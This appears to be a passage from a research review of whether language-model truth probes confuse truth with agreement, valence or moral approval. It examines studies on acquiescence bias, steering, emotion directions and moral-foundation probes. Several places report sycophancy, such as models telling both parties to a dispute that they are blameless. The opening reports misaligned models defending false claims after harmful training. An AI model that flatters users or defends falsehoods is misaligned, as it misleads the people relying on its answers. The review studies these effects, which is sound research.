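One of the two categories with the largest shifts is therefore factual and the other evaluative. "Stalin was a great leader" is an evaluation, but the statements in that row also contain factual claims, such as that Stalin's firm hand saved the Soviet Union. They are paired with plain historical facts about famines and killings. The prompt that generated the pairs defined the true member as the "factually correct / morally aligned / good stance", and nobody checked the labels separately. So "false" in this row means factually wrong for some statements and morally repugnant for others.

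If the truth direction mainly tracked approval, and harmful training changed what the model approves of, the simple moral claims should have moved most. But the three rows of false, offensive factual claims shifted by an average of 0.19, 0.28 and 0.08 in the three models, while the rows of bad moral verdicts (betrayal, AI dominance, simple moral claims and violence) shifted by an average of only 0.08, 0.11 and 0.00. This counts against the approval explanation. However, the training may have left the models' moral verdicts mostly intact, since the misaligned Llama model gave harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended questions.

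The probe was not simply tracking which claims the model was now willing to defend. When the experimenters attributed a false claim to the model and then challenged it, the misaligned models defended their claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, yet the probe scores for ordinary facts hardly moved. Across the 13 categories, the rate of defence correlated at only about 0.47 with the shift in probe score, which is not statistically significant.

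### Do models say yes too often?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias, and one estimate puts it at about ten percentage points. If language models had the same bias, any probe built from "yes" and "no" answers would inherit it.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models thousands of legal texts and asked the same question about each in several ways. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a clause. Another version asked whether the clause was valid, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, turning the neutral question into a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" in every model, by between 31% and 203%. In most models, "no" also became more common when the question was "Do you disagree?",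 where it means agreement. Braun concludes that these models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

Llama 3.3 70B, which several of the probing studies used, was the exception. It answered "no" to 62% of the questions that asked whether it agreed and "yes" to 92% of those that asked whether it disagreed. With the neutral wording, it rejected the first option only 48% of the time. This looks like a tendency to reject the suggested answer, and yes-saying could explain its probe results only if it had the opposite tendency. The data all come from the legal domain, and the German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

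Yes/no moral questions confound the verdict with the word "yes" and the position of the option on the page. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the three across 20 moral dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials. Bias was widespread but varied between models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface features of the answer rather than the verdict.

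Models do side with users in moral conflicts, though. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a case in which a model tells each party to the same dispute that they are not at fault. The two verdicts cannot both be right, so at least one is due to who is asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their moral judgments also differ systematically between replying to the person concerned and assessing the same act independently.

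Human preference ratings may not be the main cause of models' agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 at successive stages of training, using stories whose narrators other people had judged to be in the wrong. The base model validated the narrator in 14% of its usable replies. This rose to 62% after training on example conversations, then fell to 52% after training on preferences. Agreement also has limits. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), eight models facing moral dilemmas accommodated views close to their own but not those beyond a certain distance, which varied by model.

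### Where an agreement confound is most likely

Early layers are the most exposed to this confound, because they represent agreement strongly and truth faintly. Buchan's steering direction also had its largest effect at layer 8 and almost none at layer 24. Ying and colleagues read their probes at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The same relative depth in Qwen3-30B is about layer 20 of 48, roughly where the two kinds of agreement become easy to separate. Their probes were probably late enough to avoid the confound, but repeating the transfer test ten layers earlier and ten layers later would show how much the results depend on the choice of layer.

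Prompts are riskiest when someone has already stated the claim, especially a friendly user who asks for agreement. With a bare sentence, there is nobody to agree with. The ethical examples of Ying and colleagues fall in between, because the user describes an act without giving an opinion on it. The reply "This is not wrong." sides with the user whether the act was good or bad. If every act appears with both verdicts, half of the replies that side with the user are true, as are half of the others, so a probe that tracked siding with the user would score 0.5. Agreement with the user therefore can't explain the transfer between facts and morals, although agreement with the raters still could.

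Probes built from "yes" and "no" answers are the most vulnerable to the agreement confound, along with difference-in-means probes whose training data contain no corrections of mistaken users. A probe that reads the last token before the reply may pick up the user's opinion before the model has computed its answer, as in the layers that Chen and colleagues identified. Probes on isolated statements avoid both problems if some of the statements are negated. For probes on chat replies, adding training examples in which the assistant correctly contradicts the user should reduce the weight on agreement, just as the forced-opposite questions reduced the weight on compliance.

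## Do "good" and "true" share one axis in language models?

By the middle layers, models seem to represent agreeing with a user separately from judging a claim true. Valence could be harder to separate from truth. If a model represented good things and true claims along the same direction, a truth probe would score approved acts high even if researchers carefully balanced the probe's training data, because the overlap would be in the model itself.

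The main evidence for a shared axis comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, which Yi-Long Lu, Jiajun Song and Wei Wang published in October 2025. They conclude that models judge what is good and what is true along one dominant dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Assent here means the model's endorsement of a claim.

### An axis built from opinions

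Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 48 layers. They asked for its view on 175 statements of opinion across 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version, the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it gave a rating from 0 to 9.

They then applied principal component analysis to find the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike a truth probe, this method needs no labels. The vectors came from the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. For this step they used 134 statements from 30 topics, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. At layer 28 this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's score along it correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model leaned towards support. No other component had a correlation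 above 0.3.

The set-up makes a result like this likely. Every prompt contains the same instructions and ends in the same words, so the vectors at the last token differ mainly because of the statement and the answer it calls for. About half of the answers are favourable, so the largest difference between the vectors could plausibly come from the answer. It is more surprising that the same direction works in other tasks.

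The researchers built two more axes in the same way. For valence, the model classified single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as "Positive" or "Negative". For truth, it judged 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and answered "right" or "wrong". The words' scores on the valence and opinion axes correlated at 0.964. The alphabet claims' scores on the truth and opinion axes correlated at 0.995. A further test with 1,000 sums, half of them wrong, gave a correlation of 0.988.

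### What steering along the axis changed

Pushing the model towards "support" made it judge news headlines as more positive, and pushing it the other way made it judge them as more negative. The answer format can't explain this, because the favourable answer was "A" in the opinion task, "M" in the headline task and a high number in other versions. A direction that merely favoured the letter A would not have carried over.

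A control experiment also tested whether steering along the axis affected every kind of choice. The model had to pick one of two words, with only a row of X's for context. Steering changed its choices on 80 evaluative pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", with a slope of 0.80. On 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple", the slope was 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero.

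This control shows that the axis carries something evaluative, but the word list makes it weak evidence that valence and truth share that axis. A quarter of the evaluative pairs are about knowledge, including "true" and "false", "accurate" and "inaccurate", and "real" and "fake". The valence axis uses words from the same list, so it would overlap with truth to some extent by construction.

Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When the claim was that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, a push towards "right" led the model to write that "i" comes before "h". When asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasized the differences between them under a push towards "no" and how animals are classified under a push towards "yes". Lu and colleagues call the first kind of answer a coherent hallucination, because the conclusion follows from the reasons but the reasons are false.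 Such answers became more common in all eight models tested, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, when the researchers pushed against the right answer.

They also had the 14-billion-parameter model evaluate 30 contested statements. Its reasoning was sound in 66.7% of cases under the strongest push towards opposition and in 36.7% under the strongest push towards support. Eight of the 30 statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. Defending these requires false premises, which may account for part of the gap.

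These results show that the direction influences verdicts, but not that it represents truth. In every factual test, the positive end of the axis corresponded to "right" or "yes", so a direction that meant "answer favourably" would have produced the same errors and invented reasons.

### Matching scores from different directions

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 look like proof that the axes are the same, but two perpendicular axes can produce them. Suppose a model has one direction for truth and another, at right angles to it, for giving a favourable answer. Every true claim scores about 1 on both, every false claim scores about −1 on both, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two sets of scores have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01 each, so their correlation is

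r = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

although the cosine similarity of the directions is 0. Noise of 0.19 would give the published figure for valence, and noise of 0.07 the one for truth.

The correlation is so high because both axes put the same claims on the same side. The direction derived from opinions about abortion and similar topics does separate true from false letter claims, which an arbitrary direction would not do. That is a finding about transfer, like the one Ying and colleagues reported between facts and morals. Calculating the correlation separately for true and false claims would be more informative. In the example it would be 0 in both groups.

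The study's supplement compares the axes directly by correlating their vectors, which gives a measure much like cosine similarity. The first column compares two versions of the opinion axis, one from the A/B answers and one from the ratings.

| Model | Opinion axis in the two answer formats | Opinion axis and valence axis | Opinion axis and truth axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
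| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the opinion axis has a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the valence axis and 0.64 with the truth axis. The truth and opinion axes therefore overlap only partly, since a truth axis of length 1 has a component of length 0.64 along the opinion axis and one of length 0.77 at right angles to it.

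The overlap is still far more than chance would produce. If activations effectively occupy about 100 dimensions, the upper limit that Ying and colleagues estimated for their data, two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. The first column also helps the case for a shared axis, because changing only the answer format, from a letter to a number, already lowers the similarity to 0.76 on average. Changing the task lowers it to 0.56 for valence and 0.58 for truth. The gap between the format and task results may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose layers where the first column was high.

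The table does not compare "good" with "true" directly, because both columns use the opinion axis as the reference. If the figures for the 14-billion-parameter model are cosines, the cosine between its valence and truth axes could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.99. (The limits are 0.556 × 0.640 ± 0.831 × 0.768, where 0.831 and 0.768 are the lengths of the parts perpendicular to the opinion axis.) The two axes could be nearly identical, or they could have nothing in common except that each resembles the direction for supporting an opinion. The researchers could calculate the actual value from the vectors they already have.

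### The model's answer or the right one?

Researchers can distinguish a model's verdict from the truth by looking at claims the model gets wrong. Lu and colleagues used the scores from the letter task to predict both whether the model would answer "right" and whether the claim was true.

| Model | Claims judged correctly | AUROC for the model's own answer | AUROC for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
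| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the smaller models, the scores predicted the model's own answer almost perfectly, but predicted whether the claim was true much less well. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that the axis mainly reflects the model's internal confidence rather than factual correctness. Mistral judged only about half of the claims correctly, yet its scores ranked true claims above false ones 89% of the time. This can happen when a model answers "right" to nearly everything but gives that answer a higher probability when the claim is true. A direction that tracks the upcoming answer would pick up that difference.

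The largest model is the exception. It judged 78% of the claims correctly, but its scores separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly and predicted its own answers less well. At layer 52 of 80, it apparently represented the right answer even when it later gave the wrong one. We would expect this from a truth direction but not from a direction for the final answer. One model on one task is limited evidence, but it is the study's best evidence for reading the axis as truth.

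Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent, and predict that it should hardly matter when a model only has to calculate 3 + 8. They do not report that test, and they did not reverse the factual question by asking, for example, whether it is *wrong* that "a" comes before "b". Answering "yes" to that question means the claim is false, so this wording would distinguish a direction for saying "yes" from one for truth.

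The letter claims also have no valence, so the comparison includes no cases where good and true conflict. Unwelcome truths and flattering falsehoods would provide such cases. If good and true share an axis, "Everyone you love will die" should score lower than an equally certain neutral fact, and "Everyone in this town is kind and brave" should score higher than a neutral falsehood. If the axis tracks only whether the model classifies a sentence as true, the sentence's valence should not affect its score.

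### Valence without a verdict

A valence direction can be found without asking the model for a judgment. For *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, anger and a neutral baseline. Averaging the activations for each category gives nine vectors, and the valence direction is the direction along which these vectors differ most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

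Radwan then erased the direction at every layer while the models processed the reviews. Sentiment classification accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which was left at about chance level. Erasing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points. Radwan takes this as causal evidence that the models use the direction to represent sentiment.

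That conclusion goes too far. The accuracy is that of a separate classifier trained on the intact activations, not of the model's own answers. A classifier that relies on one direction will fail when that direction is removed, whether or not the model used it. Training a new classifier on the altered activations would show how much information about sentiment remained.

The random directions are also a weak control. In an activation vector of (10, 0.1), erasing the first number removes nearly all of the vector and erasing the second removes almost nothing, although both directions have the same length. Activations probably vary a lot along a valence direction, so erasing it changes them more than erasing a random direction does.

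Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this. They extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and adjusted how much they erased so that the activations changed by the same amount as with random directions. They also measured the model's own choice between "positive" and "negative". On tweets, erasing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the random control in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A probe given only the eight emotion scores classified about 90% of the tweets correctly, so the emotion directions contained information about sentiment, but the models made little use of it.

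If a model's verdict on sentiment hardly depends on its emotion directions, something else must produce it, possibly the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering along this axis changed headline ratings in the same 3-billion-parameter model and in all four families that Lu and colleagues tested. Steering with Radwan's valence direction changed the tone of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. If the two were the same direction, steering with either should work in the same models. The comparison is rough, because rating a headline is a different task from writing cheerful text and the model versions differ. Still, it suggests that models represent how pleasant a text is separately from how favourably they will judge it.

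Neither Radwan nor Khan and colleagues tested whether erasing valence changes judgments of truth. Adding factual questions to the same procedure would be enough to test directly for a shared axis.

Valence may not have a single direction across a model's layers. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) collected activations for 171 emotions in two open models. The main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of the emotions' pleasantness, at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 16 and, for one set of stories, was near zero two layers later. In Apertus-8B, it became strong only in the second half of the network, and the valence directions at different layers had low cosine similarity. A comparison between valence and truth at one layer may therefore not hold at the next.

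Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, locates good and bad news at different depths in three small models. In each set of three prompts, the user has been accepted by a PhD programme, has been rejected, or has only received an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from an emotional prompt into the neutral one to find which layer changed the reply most. The effect peaked 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53–66% for good news.

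The result depends on how Venkatesh identified the peak. Good news raises the score that measures the reply, and bad news lowers it. If the peak is the largest signed change rather than the largest absolute change, then for bad news the method would pick the layers where copying had the least effect. The paper's definition doesn't specify which it is, so the split between early and late layers needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of two separate valence systems.

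### Why "good" and "true" keep company in language

Psychologists have found that people use "true" partly as a word of praise. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, introduced the semantic differential, in which people rate a concept on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. The ratings fell mainly along three dimensions, which they called evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation was the largest and included the true–false scale, along with good–bad and kind–cruel.

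This finding is a reason to expect some overlap in a model trained on human writing, but it concerns adjectives applied to things. Someone who rates a friend as "true" means that the friend is loyal or genuine, whereas a claim, such as a diagnosis, can be true and unwelcome. The finding therefore suggests that the *words* "true" and "good" will have related representations, and that tests using such words will exaggerate the overlap. In the letter task, the model answered "right" or "wrong", words that English uses for both correctness and morality.

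Models confuse different kinds of good. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29, although both are grammatical. It also rated objects as more valuable when they appeared in the background of a good deed.

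A correlation of 0.40 remained after Cho and colleagues matched the sentences for predictability under the model, so differences in how unusual the sentences were did not explain the effect. Reversing the model's activations along a morality direction raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Moral value had been interfering with the price ratings, while bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected the moral ratings.

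The pattern does not amount to one general axis of goodness. Morality and grammar were separate in several large commercial models. In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences' scores on the morality and price directions correlated positively in early layers but at −0.80 at layer 17, one layer before the one Lu and colleagues chose for their axis in the same model. Cho and colleagues scored whole sentences, whereas Lu and colleagues scored the point just before a verdict. Different kinds of value may align mainly when a model has to produce a rating.

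Models can also distinguish tone from opinion when the prompt is precise. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, had three models classify 2,390 tweets about politicians as supportive, opposed or neither. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did far better when the prompt asked for the writer's opinion than when it asked for "sentiment" or emotional valence. All three models treated "sentiment" mostly as emotional valence. An angry tweet can still support its subject, so a model that represented valence and endorsement identically could not have improved so much when the wording changed.

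### What training on approval adds

Cho and colleagues found the overlap between kinds of value in base models as well as chat models, so post-training isn't necessary for it. Post-training could still strengthen it, since human raters use a single score to reward answers both for being correct and for being agreeable.

There is some evidence of a link in how reward models score text. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets meant to capture truthfulness, and these models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Reward models that others had trained on ordinary human preferences had the same lean, and it was stronger in larger models.

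Training for truth thus changed the scores of statements that mostly express values. The datasets may contain traces of a political outlook in their subjects or style. Or the underlying language model may already associate accurate claims with the views of the people who tend to make them, as Joshi and colleagues' account of a truthful speaker would predict. The study measured the scores that reward models give, so it remains open whether a truth direction inside a chat model has the same political lean.

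In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied the activations of a chat model, Qwen3-8B. In their conversations, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only "+1" or "-1". Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph starts to satisfy it at some point. Subtracting the average activation before that point from the average after it gives a direction for being on the right track.

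The direction tracked success in quite different tasks. It scored correct code above corrupted versions of the same code. After the model solved a mathematics problem, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct, and "yes" scored higher than "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the order reversed, so the direction was not simply a signal for saying "yes". The study of the Valence-Assent Axis lacks this kind of reversal.

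Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "grapefruit". They used direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Before training, the chosen word scored highest among the options in 21% of trials, about chance level. After training, it did so in 36%. In ordinary sentences, the scores of preferred words also rose about 25 times as much as those of other words. When told to use their preferred word in naming parts of a program, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they also did when steered towards high confidence.

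Approval in training raised a signal that otherwise tracks whether the work is going well. This is close to the confound that matters for truth probes, and Jiang and colleagues produced it deliberately with words unrelated to truth. However, the axis is not a truth probe, and they did not test it on true and false statements. Their main results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

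The signal probably exists before post-training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that training models with rewards and punishments in a neutral maze uses a representation already in the base model that estimates how well things are going relative to the model's goals. The direction for punishment aligned with negative emotion concepts and promoted words for failure and impossibility. This evidence suggests that reward, success and pleasant feeling are linked in language models. Truth would be linked to them through success, since a correct answer is usually a successful one.

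This affects which kind of shared axis could explain the transfer between facts and morals. Ying and colleagues applied their probes to replies such as "This is wrong." about someone who kicked a dog. A direction for favourable verdicts should give that reply a low score even though its label is "true". On a balanced set, it would do no better than chance, for the same reason that simple valence would not. A direction for being on the right track should give the reply a high score, because post-training teaches an assistant to say such things. It should give "This is not wrong." a low score. Scoring the ethical examples on the direction that Jiang and colleagues found would show whether it separates them as well as a truth probe does.

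## Are moral judgments stored as a single good-or-bad signal?

The explanations based on valence, approval and being on the right track all treat moral judgment as a single quantity from bad to good. If a model stored its moral judgments that way, a truth probe could sort every kind of moral claim with only a little weight on that signal, and approval would easily explain the overlap. If a model instead represents cruelty, cheating and disobedience along different directions, a single approval signal explains less of its moral judgments.

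### The moral direction in BERT

The idea of a single moral signal comes from work on BERT, an older model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and averaged BERT's vectors over the different wordings. Principal component analysis gave a main direction that accounted for about 26% of the variation, and they named it the moral direction.

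A phrase's score is its position along this direction, scaled so that "killing people" gets −1. "Killing time" scores 0.4, so the score does not depend on the verb alone. The scores correlated at 0.78 with 29 students' yes/no answers to the same moral questions, and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. The direction also identified the better of two scenarios in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, without any training on that collection.

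Schramowski and colleagues describe the score as agreement with the social norms expressed in the training text, so by their own account it measures approval. Their results don't show that BERT has only one moral signal. They used earlier work to choose positive, neutral and negative verbs, so the main difference between the vectors was most likely to be good versus bad. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for about 15% of the variation and had only a moderate correlation with people's answers, or none. A correlation of 0.79 also leaves about 38% of the variation in those answers unexplained. For example, eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although the online participants mostly approved of eating meat.

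### Five kinds of moral question

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tested whether newer models reduce ethics to a single dimension of acceptability. Ying and colleagues had used only the "commonsense" part of ETHICS, which consists of everyday scenarios. Xu and colleagues used all five parts, including those on duties (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), character (virtue) and fairness (justice). They trained a separate linear probe on each part, reading the last token of the prompt, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

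In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe's accuracy on the part of the dataset it was trained on ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four parts at layer 52 of 80. The deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue examples correctly, but the commonsense probe managed only 51% on justice, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues argue that if the models used a single good-or-bad dimension, the probes would have transferred equally well across all the parts, so the models must represent the frameworks in partly separate ways.

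This argument works only if every part asks whether something is good, and several do not.

| Part of ETHICS | What the prompt contains | Question | Would knowing whether the act is good give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | A scenario | "Is this morally acceptable?" | Yes |
| Justice | A scenario | "Is this scenario just?" | Mostly |
| Deontology | A scenario and an excuse | "Should this scenario occur?" | Only in part, since the excuse matters |
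| Virtue | A behaviour and a character trait | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" | No |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | "Which is preferable?" | No, since one is always the more pleasant |

A commonsense probe could therefore fail on virtue even if the model had a perfect good-or-bad signal. If someone kicks a dog, the trait "cruel" fits and "kind" does not, so the same bad act calls for a "yes" in one prompt and a "no" in the other. In the utilitarian part, Xu and colleagues randomized the order of the more and less pleasant scenarios, so the overall pleasantness of the prompt doesn't reveal the answer either.

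The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is harder to explain this way, because both parts ask about a single scenario. But Xu and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which depends on the probe's cut-off. Suppose a commonsense probe scores acceptable acts around +1 and unacceptable ones around −1, with the cut-off at 0. If the wording of the justice prompts adds 3 to every score, just scenarios score around 4 and unjust ones around 2. The probe then classifies all of them as acceptable and is right half the time, although it ranks every just scenario above every unjust one (an AUROC of 1). It would also be very confident in its wrong answers, and Xu and colleagues did find that their probes stayed highly confident where transfer failed.

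This problem does occur in moral probes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to pick out short sentences with moral content and tested them on descriptions of dilemmas. Their accuracy was 61% in a model with about 1 billion parameters and 54% in one with 7 billion. Yet more than 90% of the dilemmas scored higher than their own neutral counterparts, so the directions had transferred but the cut-offs had not. Until someone calculates the AUROC for the five ETHICS parts, the 51% is weak evidence against a shared axis.

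Later checks by Xu and colleagues weakened their own case. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly learned surface features of the benchmark. They still consider the uneven transfer sound because, they argue, surface cues would have transferred evenly. That holds for cues common to all five parts, but each part has its own template and style, and cues specific to one part would transfer unevenly.

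Steering along the probe directions also changed a model's preference between options A and B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. Every prompt ends in a choice between A and B, so the probes may partly have detected which letter the model was about to give.

Another of their results points towards a single signal, at least in the largest Llama model. For each scenario, they measured how strongly the deontology and utilitarian probes disagreed, as

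C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities and each c is a confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Mistral 7B had many scenarios with high conflict, but nearly half of the scenarios in Llama 3.3 70B had none. Xu and colleagues suggest that post-training may have partly merged the two frameworks into a simpler distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. Ying and colleagues found their transfer between facts and morals in this same model, so the possibility matters here. It is only a possibility, because the set of scenarios with the least conflict changed considerably when Xu and colleagues retrained the probes on resampled data.

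In three models, including these two, answers were also less consistent when conflict was high, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so harder scenarios could have produced both the conflict and the inconsistency.

### What six moral foundations have in common

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation in three OLMo base models. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one raising the moral concern and the other a matched neutral one. If the cosine similarities between the six probes' directions were close to 1, the model would have little more than a detector for moral content.

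In the smallest model, the mean cosine between pairs of moral directions was 0.26 at layer 7. Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register (such as formal or casual style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their mean cosine was 0.013. Six directions would all have pairwise cosines of 0.26 if each combined a shared part of length 0.51 with a part of its own of length 0.86, because 0.51² = 0.26. On this reading, the moral directions have a part in common, but it is the smaller part of each.

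Comparison with neutral text can create a shared direction by itself. In another control, Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral kinds of text with a single set of neutral sentences, and the mean cosine rose to 0.53. Giving each moral sentence its own neutral counterpart removes most of this effect, so the effect probably isn't the source of the 0.26.

It is less clear what the shared part represents, because the probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. Suppose that a model adds a direction a to its activations for approved acts, subtracts it for disapproved acts and does neither for neutral sentences. If the moral sentences are split evenly between approved and disapproved acts, the two contributions cancel, and a difference-in-means direction contains no approval. If three quarters describe disapproved acts, the direction contains (0.25 − 0.75)a = −0.5a.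 The shared part could be disapproval in the second case, but in the first it could only mark that a sentence is about morality. Counting the approved and disapproved acts in the dataset would show how far approval could account for the shared part.

Valence or emotional charge could also explain the shared part, and the non-moral probes do not rule this out. The six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, whereas tense, topic and sentiment have no obvious reason to share a direction. A fairer comparison would use six kinds of unpleasant but non-moral event, such as illness, bad weather and lost luggage, each with a neutral counterpart. Reblitz-Richardson says the main missing control is a similar one that uses emotional but non-moral sentences, and claims only that the shared part is specific to morality relative to the six concepts tested. The cosine between the existing sentiment probe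 and each moral direction would show how far the two overlap.

The shared part forms while the model learns to predict text, so it doesn't depend on human ratings of the model's answers. In the smallest model, the mean cosine between the moral directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29. If the shared part is approval, the model learned it from the text.

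### How separate are the directions?

It is also uncertain whether the six directions are separate. Two probes with a cosine near 0 can still rank statements alike, so testing whether the care probe also picks out sentences about loyalty would be more informative than measuring the angle between the care and loyalty probes.

The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in the 7-billion-parameter model with vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets, lower than the mean cosine of 0.41 between directions for *different* foundations within the original dataset, computed by the same method. Much of this gap may be noise, because the vignettes supplied only five sentences per foundation, but it is hard to say how much of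 each direction reflects the foundation and how much reflects the particular sentences.

This also affects the results on moral dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson generated 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations, and trained a probe for each pair to separate its dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Averaged over layers, about 9% of the squared length of a pair's probe direction lay in the plane of its own two foundation directions, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Probe directions were also more similar for pairs that shared a foundation, with a mean cosine of 0.27, than for pairs that didn't, with a mean of 0.20.

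So there is some compositional structure, but Reblitz-Richardson interprets the large remainder as the model's representation of moral conflict before it settles on a judgment. Noise and writing style could account for much of the remainder, since each direction came from only 16 pairs of sentences and the dilemmas are more like stories than the single-foundation sentences are. The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part within the plane, but this doesn't show that the model left the dilemmas unresolved. If it sided with care in half of the care-authority dilemmas and with authority in the rest, the average would look just as balanced.

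In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. They contrasted breaches of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, with breaches of ordinary social convention written in the same one-sentence format. People disapprove of both, so some of the disapproval should cancel. In 14 models, they built a direction for each foundation from about 200 scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions worked slightly better than chance in every base model. Even at the best layer, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

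Yu and colleagues conclude that models have several moral dimensions instead of one dimension of harm. They checked the emotional tone of the scenarios with a word-based sentiment tool. On its scale from −1 to 1, loyalty scenarios averaged +0.21, authority scenarios −0.19 and breaches of convention +0.01, so a uniformly negative tone cannot explain the contrasts. But the tool hardly measures how bad an act is, since it gave the care scenarios, which concern harm to others, an average of −0.07. People presumably condemn betrayal more strongly than poor table manners, so a model that tracked the strength of disapproval could distinguish moral breaches from conventional ones without having separate moral foundations.

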